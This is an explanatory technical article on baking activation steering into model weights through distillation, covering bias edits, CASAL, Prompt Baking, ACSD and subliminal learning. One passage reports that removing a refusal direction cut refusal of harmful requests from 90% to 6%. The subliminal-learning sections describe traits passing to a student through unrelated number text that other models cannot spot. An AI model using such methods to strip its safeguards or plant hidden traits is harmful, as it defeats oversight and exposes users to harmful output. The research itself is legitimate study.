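# Baking activation steering into model weights by repeated distillation

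## What does it mean to bake steering into a model's weights?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model runs, a program adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing the next word. This shifts the output towards a trait such as cheerfulness or caution. Removing the vector restores the old behaviour. Baking tries to make the shift permanent by training an unsteered copy of the model on the steered model's outputs. If the training succeeds, the copy behaves like the steered model without needing the vector. The copy can then produce training data for another round, with or without the vector added again.

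### Adding a vector to a running model

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is just the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores (logits) are converted into probabilities for the next token.

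Since the layers communicate by addition, an outsider can add something too, and whatever goes in stays in unless a later layer cancels it. The question is what to add. Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, point out that steering does not need this to hold exactly or for every concept, only well enough that a push in the right direction has a predictable effect. The usual way to find the direction is to run the model on examples that show the trait and on examples that do not, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

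v = (mean of h over examples with the trait) − (mean of h over examples without it)

Here h is the residual stream and v is the steering vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the common recipes for v. Activation Addition uses a single contrasting pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition uses many. With one pair, v contains every difference between the two prompts, wanted or not. Averaging over many pairs cancels most of the accidental differences and leaves those that are consistent across pairs.

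Steering itself is one line of arithmetic. At the chosen layer, h becomes

h + αv

where α, the steering strength, sets the size of the push and a negative α pushes away from the trait. The value of α means little by itself, because it depends on how long v and h are. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, scale the push to the length of the current activation, and settled on 5% of that length for two Qwen3 models and 30% for two DeepSeek ones. In the experiments of *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), by contrast, the steering vector often had to be about as long as the activation or longer.

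Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as the strength α increases, the model's predictions converge to the same ones for every prompt. The stream that reaches the end of a steered model is h + αv + R(α), where v is the steering vector and R(α) is the later layers' reaction to it. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so R(α) stays bounded while αv grows without limit. The model also rescales the stream before computing the final scores, which shrinks the prompt's share towards nothing as α increases. The scores therefore converge to a fixed list that depends only on v. At a strength of 200, models steered towards joy had "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among their ten most likely next tokens.

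Damage sets in well before that limit. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that training leaves a model's activations in a thin region of the space, and that a larger push moves them further outside it, where the remaining layers decode them less reliably. This is more a modelling assumption than a measurement. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived, for a simplified model, that the average prediction error rises with the square of α when α is near zero, and they found the same local U-shape in real language models. On this account, any steering increases the error, but a small push increases it very little.

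The square law may help to reconcile two seemingly opposed findings. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 papers and concluded that representation engineering tends not to degrade a model's capabilities strongly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 under steering, against about 88 for prompting. The steering average covers all trials, including imitations of public figures, which steering handled badly, so it is weak evidence about a well-chosen vector at a modest strength. In practice, people look for a range of strengths in which the trait is visible and the text is still sound. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest strength before the output degenerates, then searching below it.

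### Teacher and student

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is often larger. In baking, the two begin as the same model, except that only the teacher runs with the steering vector.

The student can imitate at two levels of detail. In the simpler version the teacher writes responses and the student trains on them by ordinary fine-tuning, learning to predict each token of the text in turn. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, note that this needs no access to the teacher's probabilities. The other version uses those probabilities: at every position the student tries to match the teacher's whole distribution over possible next tokens. The standard measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much worse the student's probabilities predict the teacher's choices than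 the teacher's own probabilities do:

D_KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) log( q(a) / p(a) )

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, where q(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and p(a) is the student's. It equals zero only when the teacher and student give every token the same probability.

Suppose a response has just finished its first sentence. The teacher, steered towards short answers, assigns probability 0.7 to stopping, 0.2 to starting another sentence and 0.1 to starting a list. The student assigns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.20 with natural logarithms, and training lowers it mainly by raising the student's probability of stopping. Training on a sampled response would instead use a single draw from the teacher's distribution, most likely a stop. Over many draws, both methods train the student towards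 the same distribution, but sampling adds noise.

The two models can be compared on text from either the teacher or the student. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the response and the teacher provides its next-token probabilities for each token, so the student is trained on the contexts its own output produces.

Many of these experiments train the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a full update has 16 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they have only 64,000. After training, one can compute BA once and add it to W, which leaves a model of the original shape.

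### One round, with brevity as the trait

A round is one cycle of generating data from a teacher and training a student on that data. Brevity is a convenient example because it is harmless and easy to measure.

The first step is to compute the steering vector. The model runs on each of a few hundred questions twice, once with a request for a long answer and once with a request for a short one. For the short request, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) used the wording "Give a very brief summary response, without preamble." The vector is the average residual stream at the last token of the short-answer prompts minus the same average for the long-answer prompts. A small trial at several strengths then shows which ones shorten answers and which ones make them break down.

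The next step is to generate training data. The model answers new questions that make no request about length, while the program adds αv. Asked for the capital of Australia, the unsteered model might produce a paragraph on how the city came to be chosen, while the steered model gives only the name. Each training example pairs the plain question with the short answer. It contains neither the vector nor any instruction to be brief, so the student can learn brevity only from the answers. One would normally discard garbled or wrong answers before training.

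A fresh copy of the original model, the student, then trains on what remains. Afterwards, the student answers new questions without the steering vector. Baking has worked to the extent that the student's average answer length has moved from the original model's towards the steered teacher's, without the answers getting worse in other ways.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *S3-CoT*, ran a similar round to shorten the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. They took the difference in activations between prompts asking for long and short reasoning, and used it to steer Qwen2.5-7B toward shorter reasoning at ten successive layers. Stronger steering had produced repetitive output in trials. They kept the responses that reached the right answer and trained the model on them with rank-8 LoRA. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the average response fell from 673 tokens to 522,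 while accuracy went from 54.3% to 55.4%. On medical questions, which were not in the training data, the average fell from 453 tokens to 268.

These results don't cleanly measure baking, because the filter for correct answers also shaped the training data and the training moved gradually from mild to severe shortening. The model also learned to be brief under one prompt and to answer at its usual length under another, so brevity became more a mode it could enter than a new default. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version, with conciseness as one of several traits. They steered a model, collected its outputs and fine-tuned an unsteered copy on them. They call this process steering vector distillation, a term that covers any case in which the student model learns to imitate the steering itself.

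### Reasons to bake a vector in

Glass and colleagues put steering into the weights by editing matrices directly instead of training a student. They want steering in the weights because the model then needs no intervention at run time, and because a developer can build in a behaviour before releasing the weights.

The main advantage of baking is that it makes the steered behavior easier to distribute. A steered model consists of its weights, a vector, and code that adds the vector at the right layer during the forward pass (the computation that produces each token). Anyone who receives only the weights has the unsteered model. A baked model is an ordinary set of weights, so it runs in any software that could run the original. Baking also saves a little computation, but steering adds only one vector per token, and Wehner and colleagues describe the extra computation of such methods as negligible.

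Activation steering can be turned on for one request and off for the next, at any strength. Baking it into the weights removes this flexibility, because undoing a merged fine-tune requires the old weights or more training. An unmerged LoRA is a partial exception, since it can be detached.

Some researchers care more about the steered teacher than about the final weights. Du and colleagues wanted examples of concise reasoning in the model's own style, which are hard to collect by other means. Lu and colleagues wanted token-by-token guidance for a model that has no stronger model to learn from.

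Repeating the round might help when steering strongly enough to produce a trait would ruin the text. One could steer gently, bake the result into the weights, and then steer the new model again.

### Five ways to repeat the round

"Repeating the round" can mean several procedures, which differ in where each new student starts and which model serves as the teacher. A restart trains a fresh copy of the original model each round, while a continuation keeps training the student from the previous round. The teacher that generates the next data can be the latest student, either as it stands or with the steering vector applied again (re-steering), or it can be the steered original model in every round.

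The five combinations that matter here all start with the same first round, which distills the steered original model into an unsteered copy of itself. They differ from the second round on.

| Loop | Teacher from round 2 on | Student starts as | Reset each round | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steer once, copy with restart | Latest student, unsteered | Original model | Student's weights | Teacher's outputs only |
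| B: steer once, copy with continuation | Latest student, unsteered | Latest student | Nothing | Weights and outputs |
| C: re-steer with restart | Latest student plus vector | Original model | Student's weights | Teacher's outputs; the vector enters again |
| D: re-steer with continuation | Latest student plus vector | Latest student | Nothing | Weights and outputs; the vector enters again |
| E: fixed steered teacher | Original model plus vector | Latest student | Teacher, always the same | Student's weights |

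In C and D the vector is the one computed on the original model, unless the text states that someone recomputed it.

In the loops with a restart, only the data a student produces passes to the next student. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used this design for most of the experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, training each model in a chain on text from the one before. These chains differ from loop A in that the trait came from fine-tuning on a small set of examples instead of from a steering vector. They also ran chains in which the weights carry over, as in loop B, but with a different kind of training, which rewards the model for preferring one response to another.

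Lu and colleagues use a method close to loop E. Their steered teacher stays frozen for 200 updates while the student keeps training, and at each update the student writes fresh text for the teacher to score, so there is almost no boundary between rounds. No published experiment seems to run loop C or D for several rounds, so any claims about them have to rest on single rounds, on chains such as those of Roe and colleagues, or on theory.

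## How is a steered model's behaviour put into the weights?

All five loops begin by moving a steered model's behaviour into a set of weights. The simplest kind of steering adds a constant vector after a layer. This is equivalent to changing one of the layer's parameters, so it can be put into the weights without training. Other kinds require training a student model, and the training methods differ in what the student imitates and whose text it trains on.

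### Writing the vector into a bias

In most transformers, a layer ends by multiplying its internal values z by a matrix W, adding a fixed vector b (a bias), and adding the result to the residual stream h. Steering after the layer then adds αv:

h + Wz + b + αv = h + Wz + (b + αv)

The right-hand side describes an unsteered layer whose bias is b + αv. Its output is exactly the same as the steered layer's for every prompt and at every position. If the stream has 4,096 numbers, the edit changes 4,096 parameters out of several billion. Steering at several layers requires editing one bias per layer.

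*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) gives the formula for a slightly harder case. The method makes answers more truthful by adding vectors inside a layer's attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. Since each head's vector is constant, their effects on the stream add up to a single bias per layer:

b = α Σ Qᵢ(σᵢθᵢ)

The sum is over the heads i, where θᵢ is the steering direction for head i, σᵢ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and Qᵢ is the matrix that maps the head's output into the residual stream. The paper comes with an already edited Llama 2 7B.

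A constant offset has to be stored in a bias. Glass and colleagues write that it "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is true of the weight matrices, because Wz depends on z and no change to W adds the same vector for every z. Many models, including the Llama family, have no bias at this point, so one has to add the parameter and run the model in software that accepts it.

Glass and colleagues chose a kind of steering that does fit into the matrices. For a direction d of length one, they replaced every matrix W that writes to the stream with

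W + a·ddᵀW

The product dᵀWz measures how much of the direction d is in the layer's original output, and the edit multiplies that amount by 1 + a. Setting a to −1 removes the direction. In five models, removing or reducing a refusal direction cut the average share of harmful requests refused from 90% to 6%. Amplifying a brevity direction cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61, though those prompts already asked for a brief answer. Amplification can only strengthen a direction already present in the output, whereas a bias adds the direction regardless of the prompt. These matrix edits survive later fine-tuning almost intact, though the behaviour sometimes does not.

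A bias cannot reproduce steering that covers only some positions. Many programs steer only while the model writes its response, but a bias also acts on the prompt, so the response tokens attend to an altered representation of the question. A bias also cannot reproduce steering scaled to the size of the activation, such as the α‖h‖d that Lu and colleagues add, where ‖h‖ is the length of h, because the amount added changes from token to token. A matrix cannot reproduce it either, because ‖h‖ is not a linear function of h. *WAQS* (2026) extends exact absorption to input-dependent steering of the form Mh + c, where M is a fixed matrix and c is a fixed vector. If the next operation is a linear map W, it produces WMh + Wc, so WM can replace W and Wc can go into the bias.

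Exact absorption recovers none of the coherence lost to steering, because the edited model gives every token the same probability as the steered model did. Other changes to the weights reduce coherence in a similar way. *Why Steering Works* compares steering vectors, LoRA and direct training of one layer's weights in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying each change by an adjustable number m. It uses pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without. The ratio of their probabilities measures preference for the trait, and their combined probability measures whether the model still produces sensible answers. For all three methods, preference rose steadily at small m and then levelled off, while the measure of sensible answers peaked near m = 0 and fell on either side.

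### Training activations towards the vector

A developer can also train the model until its activations resemble steered ones. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, did this with an honesty vector in Llama-2-13b-chat. The vector came from true and false statements, each shown with an instruction to act as an honest or a dishonest persona. Ackerman then trained attention weights in layers 11 to 17 to reduce, up to a constant factor,

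(1 − cos(h, v)) / 2

where cos(h, v) is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the vector. This loss is zero when the two point the same way and one when they point in opposite directions.

This target is odd if the aim is to copy steering. A steered activation h + αv still contains h, and so keeps the prompt's information, whereas an activation with zero loss points along v whatever the prompt was. Ackerman added a smaller next-token loss to stop the output from degenerating, and found that too much tuning produced gibberish, much as oversteering does.

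In a small but promising test on 20 morally ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the tuned model more honest than the original in 65% of comparisons and less honest in 15%. Live steering scored 60% and 20%, which is not significantly different from the tuned model with so few questions. A model given ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% each way, but it had trained only on choosing the letter A or B for true-or-false questions. That it didn't become more honest in free text is therefore little evidence about fine-tuning on text from a steered model. Using a vector to guide training was not entirely new, since Wehner and colleagues describe a scheme from 2023 in which an honesty vector guides the training of a LoRA.

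Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, used a loss that fits steering better. Their target is the steered activation itself:

‖(h + αv) − h′‖²

Here h is the original model's activation and h′ is the activation in the model being trained. If v were the same for every prompt, a constant bias would minimise this loss and training would be unnecessary. CASAL instead uses two opposite vectors: one moves the target towards abstaining for unknown questions, and the other moves it away from abstaining for known ones. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and labelled it known if at least seven were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. The trained layer has to push in a direction that depends on the activation, which a constant bias cannot do.

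The method needs little computation because the loss involves only one layer and one position, the last token of the question. It reduced false answers at least as much with 640 examples as the conventional methods did with 12,800, and it used less than a thirtieth as much computation per token as LoRA training. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, but accuracy on known questions fell from 91.1% to 85.1% on one of the three question sets.

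### Fine-tuning on the steered model's text

Distillation works from outputs instead of activations. For a response y that the steered teacher q wrote to a prompt x, ordinary fine-tuning has the student p minimise

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where yₜ is the response's token number t and y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it. Averaged over many responses, this loss equals the KL divergence from teacher to student, measured over whole responses, plus a term that the student cannot change. A perfect student would therefore reproduce the teacher, incoherent responses included.

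If one keeps only the teacher's responses that pass a check, the student learns the teacher's distribution over those responses, which may be better than the teacher's overall behaviour. Writing the vector into a bias does not allow this filtering.

Du and colleagues' experiment on shorter reasoning shows how much the selection matters. They first tried different layers and strengths on 100 problems. Weak steering left the length unchanged, strong steering produced endless repetition, and no setting was best for every model. They then sampled Qwen2.5-7B at three mild strengths and tested two filters. One compares each final answer with the known solution. The other needs no solutions and keeps a problem only if the model gives the same answer at every reasoning length. This agreement filter kept 4,564 of 6,838 grade-school mathematics problems, and the retained answer was correct for all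 but four of those.

The two filters produced similar students. The student trained on the agreement-filtered data averaged 534 tokens and 55.0% accuracy on the four mathematics benchmarks, against 522 tokens and 55.4% for the student trained on checked answers. However, the agreement filter keeps fewer problems when the model's answers are less consistent. With Llama 3 8B, it kept only 517 of the 6,838 problems, and these were probably the easy ones. Du and colleagues also found that training only on the shortest reasoning compressed the model's reasoning too far and hurt accuracy, so they shortened it gradually.

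Plain fine-tuning on text can reproduce some of the internal change as well as the behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that the student models' activations shifted towards the teacher's steering vector under both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, trained the student on the teacher's whole distribution instead of on sampled tokens. The behaviour they wanted to bake came from a prompt, so their teacher was the model with the prompt and their student was the same model without it. The teacher writes N responses, and the student minimises

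(1/N) Σ Σ D_KL( q(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

where the outer sum runs over the responses and the inner sum over the positions t in each. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. For that reason, adding up the divergences token by token, along text drawn from the teacher, estimates the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses.

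Makwana's blog post *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights* applies the same objective to steering, with the steered model as q and the unsteered copy as p. Makwana's code steers only the response tokens, and an edited bias could not reproduce this exactly.

Prompt Baking is good evidence that the objective works. Bhargava and colleagues baked in prompts containing worked examples for six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Without any prompt, the baked models came within 1.4% of the prompted model's accuracy on every benchmark. Baking in one benchmark's examples lowered accuracy on the others by at most 3.4%. Models baked with instruction prompts, such as one to be always sad, came within 8% of the prompted performance. Some runs took five minutes. Sadness rose smoothly during training, so stopping early gave a milder version of the trait. A developer could stop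 early to recover some of the control over strength that baking removes. Bhargava and colleagues went on to prompt and bake the same model repeatedly.

However, a prompt usually leaves a model coherent, while a strong steering vector may not. These results show that a student can learn a coherent teacher's output distribution, but not that it would repair a distribution that steering had damaged.

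Storing the teacher's whole next-token distributions for a thousand responses of 500 tokens each would take about 150 gigabytes, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per number. It is usually easier to run the teacher again during training.

Fine-tuning on samples and matching probabilities on the teacher's text both train the student only on text the teacher wrote. A teacher steered towards short answers rarely writes a third paragraph, so the training data contains almost none. If a half-trained student does reach a third paragraph, it has had little training on how to continue from there and may write an answer as long as it did before. On-policy distillation is meant to fix this mismatch between the training text and the student's own text.

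### Letting the student write

On-policy distillation corrects the student on text that the student wrote. If the student starts an unnecessary third paragraph, a teacher steered towards brevity can assign a high probability to stopping there. Training updates the student, which then writes new text, so the training data reflects its current behaviour.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has a worked solution in its prompt. The teacher's weights stay at their initial values, which made training more stable than updating them along with the student's. Lu and colleagues kept this arrangement but replaced the worked solution with a steering vector, and they call their method Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation (ACSD).

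They made the change because a solution at the start of a long context seems to lose influence as the response grows, whereas a steering vector is added at every position. On the same student-written texts, the training signal from the solution-prompted teacher was 97% as large as the steered teacher's in the first 2,000 tokens, but 66% as large beyond 16,000.

### Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation step by step

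The first step is to find a direction for each model. Lu and colleagues sampled four attempts at each of 512 mathematics problems. They counted an attempt as successful if it reached the correct answer within a token budget, which was 8,192 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model they studied most closely. All other attempts, including correct ones that ran over the budget, formed the contrast group. They scaled the activation at each token within the budget to length one, then averaged the activations in each group. The direction d is the successful group's average minus the contrast group's, scaled to length one.

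For that model, 914 attempts succeeded, 913 were correct but late, and 221 failed. About four-fifths of the contrast group, which combines the late and failed attempts, had the right answer, so d is largely a direction for finishing sooner. Control experiments support this interpretation. A direction computed only from early and late correct attempts also improved the student. A direction computed from correct and incorrect attempts of matched length improved accuracy at first, then lowered it below that of the original model. Random, shuffled and reversed directions all lowered accuracy as training went on.

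The second step is to build the teacher. A frozen copy of the original model runs with

h + α‖h‖d

at one layer, starting from the last prompt position, which predicts the first response token. To choose the layer and strength, Lu and colleagues cut attempts from the contrast group a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and let the model finish them. At layer 18 with α = 0.3, the share of correct endings rose from 26.6% to 66.0%.

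Training then runs for 200 updates, with 32 problems in each. The student, which trains a LoRA, writes one response per problem, and both models compute their next-token distributions along it. The loss at each position is

Σ min( q(a) log( q(a) / p(a) ), τ )

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and q and p are the teacher's and student's distributions. This is the KL divergence with each token's contribution capped at τ = 0.06, so that a few tokens cannot dominate the training. The loss for a response is the average over its positions. The teacher's direction and strength never change, as loop E requires.

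Lu and colleagues evaluated the students on four sets of competition mathematics problems. They compared ACSD with OPSD and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a problem and rewards the correct ones. They also tested the original model with steering applied throughout its response. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

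| Model | Original | Original, steered | GRPO | OPSD | ACSD student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 25.6 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4 | 13.8 | 43.1 | 43.3 | 44.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1 | 62.2 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.3 |

ACSD scored highest on all five models, though sometimes narrowly. Leads of a point or less mean little, because each set has only 30 problems and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 25 updates and chose among them. In a separate run of 100 updates on the first model, OPSD ended at 67.4%, slightly below its starting score. The gains over the original models are more convincing, since they appear in every row.

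The method also raised DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's scores on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of coding problems. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 12 attempts (pass@12) rose from 65.7% to 70.9%, compared with 67.4% after GRPO and 66.3% after OPSD. The share solved on a single attempt rose less, from 49.6% to 51.0%.

### A poor writer can be a good teacher

Steering the whole response cut DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.6% to 25.6%, as the table's column for the steered original shows. Surprisingly, a student trained with that steered model as its teacher reached 71.9%. Writing the intervention into the weights exactly, if that were possible, would produce a much worse model.

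The difference probably lies in which model writes the text. When the steered model writes, every token becomes part of the context for the next, so early damage carries forward. Steering towards finishing may also be harmful before any reasoning has taken place. When the student writes, the teacher only predicts the next token at each step, in a context produced without steering. Its predictions also vary with that context. Where the student was presenting a final answer, the training signal favoured words such as "therefore" over "but" and "however". Where the student was expressing uncertainty, it discouraged "probably" and encouraged "wait" and "actually".

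The student must also have copied the teacher only in part, because a student that matched the teacher's probabilities in every context would behave exactly like the steered model and also score 25.6%. The gain therefore depends on stopping well short of full imitation. The small learning rate and the use of only 200 updates limited how much the student could change. The effect of much longer training on accuracy is an open question, and an important one for loop E.

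Capping the loss also restrains the student, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Clipping Reverses Correction* that it can push the student's probabilities away from the teacher's. They also compared OPSD runs that differed only in whether they used the cap. The capped runs produced substantially more responses that fell into repetition and never recovered.

In the earlier brevity example, a cap can push the student away from the teacher. The teacher assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to stopping, another sentence and a list, while the student assigns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. These three options contribute about 0.39, −0.08 and −0.11 to the divergence. A cap of 0.06 replaces the 0.39 with a constant, so slightly raising the student's probability of stopping no longer reduces the loss. The other two terms still fall when the student makes another sentence or a list more likely.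 A small training step therefore lowers the probability of stopping and raises the other two, moving all three away from the teacher's values. ACSD's students improved despite the cap, so such reversals cannot have dominated their training, but they would have more chances to add up over many rounds.

The choice of divergence also matters. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small steering module on student-written text while the model's own weights stay frozen. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, worked best in its comparison of losses. The KL divergence from student to teacher was a close second, and the KL divergence from teacher to student did substantially worse. It is unknown whether this ranking holds when the student's own weights are trained.

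Two other methods use steered teachers with narrower aims. *SafeSteer* (2026) steers a model towards refusing harmful requests and applies the distillation loss only to tokens that matter for safety. It needed only 100 training samples and reduced general ability only slightly, but it depends on the original model already being able to refuse. *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps OPSD's worked solution and uses steering to correct its side effects. An OPSD student can learn to cite a solution that it cannot see, and to stop reconsidering doubtful steps. The method therefore steers the teacher away from mentioning the solution and towards reconsideration. The resulting student cited a solution and reconsidered steps at the same rates as the original model, and its accuracy was higher than with plain OPSD.

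### Data, compute and mismatch

| Method | What it matches | Training text | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited bias | The steered computation, exactly | None | Finding the vector |
| Activation training | The vector's direction or the steered activation | Prompts, sometimes with short answers | Training one or a few layers |
| Sampled text | The teacher's chosen tokens | Teacher's, written once | Generation, then ordinary fine-tuning |
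| Probabilities on teacher text | The teacher's full distribution | Teacher's, written once | The same, plus running the teacher over each text |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's full distribution | Student's, written afresh throughout | Generation and a teacher pass at every update |

CASAL needed 640 questions to teach a model when to abstain, SafeSteer needed 100 samples to strengthen refusal, and ACSD used 6,400 student responses to improve difficult reasoning. These amounts can't be used to rank the methods, because the traits and models differ. ACSD's steering vector required much less data than its student training. A vector computed from 64 attempts at 16 problems led to a student with 70.8% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for a vector computed from the full set of 2,048 attempts.

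Computing time is easier to compare within one study. In Lu and colleagues' coding experiment, 200 updates of ACSD took 60 GPU-hours. Sampling attempts and computing the direction brought the total to 79, not counting the search for a layer and strength. OPSD took 62 GPU-hours and GRPO took 101, though GRPO ran for 450 updates and trained on responses up to four times as long. Fine-tuning on sampled text doesn't require generating new responses at every update, and researchers can store the text, inspect it and reuse it for several students.

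The mismatch between training text and the student's own text is smaller in baking than in ordinary distillation, because the teacher and student begin with the same weights. This mismatch grows with steering strength, as the teacher's responses move away from anything the student would write. For a mild vector that doesn't degrade the responses, training on filtered samples from the teacher is probably enough. Lu and colleagues used a more disruptive vector on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and most of the steered teacher's responses to the competition problems were wrong. A correctness filter would have discarded most of that data, while on-policy training could still use the teacher's token-by-token feedback.

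## Does the student learn the steering vector or only its visible effects?

A student trained on a steered teacher's short answers could become brief in two ways. It could learn to write short answers, as it would from any author's short answers. Or training could shift its activations along the teacher's steering vector, which would also give it the vector's other effects. The difference matters most over repeated rounds, because side effects can build up. Researchers can distinguish the two by training students on teacher's text that shows no sign of the trait. In those experiments, students of steered teachers learn a direction close to the steering vector. Researchers disagree about whether students of prompted teachers do the same.

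### Traits carried by unrelated text

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, calling it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to love owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student tended to name owls. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, but mostly not when teacher and student came from different base models. Other language models could not identify the animal from the numbers.

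The same paper has a toy version that is easier to analyse. A small network has ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on digits through the ten outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Without training on any digits or labels, it classifies more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

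Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. If a student shares the teacher's starting weights and the teacher has moved only slightly, one small step of imitation cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. A simplified version is short. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let J be the matrix that turns a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs on the training input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

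ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The component of this step along the teacher's change is proportional to

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This is a squared length, so it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs on that input, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait.

The argument requires both models to have the same J, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) bases its own account on this requirement. The argument also covers only the first training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that a whole training run stays aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

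In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran the full digit experiment and, at each step, compared the imitation gradient with the gradient that would improve digit classification. The two pointed in the same general direction on 78% of steps, but the alignment was weak, with an average cosine of 0.0075. Repeated over many steps, this weak alignment was enough to bring the average student to 55% accuracy. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before.

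Similar algebra applies to steering, where J is now the matrix that turns a small change in the activations at the steered layer into a change in outputs. Imitating a teacher steered by αv pushes the student's activations in the direction αJᵀJv, which again has no negative component along v, although JᵀJv is not the same as v. Any part of the vector that leaves the token probabilities unchanged produces no gradient, so the student can learn the vector only through its effects on the output. Those effects include shifts in the teacher's probabilities for different numbers that are too small for a reader to notice.

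### Finding the vector in the student

Blank and colleagues looked for the vector in language models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it. In their main experiments the teacher had a system prompt such as "You love cats" and wrote 10,000 number sequences, on which they trained a rank-8 LoRA student. They measured two vectors, both while the model read number tasks:

v_teacher = mean of h(original model, trait prompt) − mean of h(original model, neutral prompt)

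v_student = mean of h(student, neutral prompt) − mean of h(original model, neutral prompt)

The teacher vector is the change that the trait prompt causes in the original model's activations, and the student vector is the change that training caused in the student's. The cosine similarity between them rose steadily during training, but stayed near 0.1 when the student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. Vectors measured on number tasks share a common component whatever the trait, so the researchers also subtracted the average over traits. Teacher and student vectors for the same trait remained similar after this subtraction, while cosine similarities between vectors for different traits were mostly near zero.

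Similar directions do not show that the vector causes the behaviour, so Blank and colleagues tested for causation by adding each vector where the trait was absent and removing it where the trait was present.

| Vector | Added to the original model | Removed from a model with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher vector, while the teacher writes numbers | A student trained on the numbers acquires the preference | A student trained on the numbers acquires almost none of it |
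| Student vector, while the model answers questions | The original model expresses the preference | The student loses more than half of the preference |

The pattern held for code, paraphrased text and five other LoRA settings. It also held when the teacher had acquired its preference through fine-tuning. In that case, removing the student vector eliminated over 80% of the student's preference.

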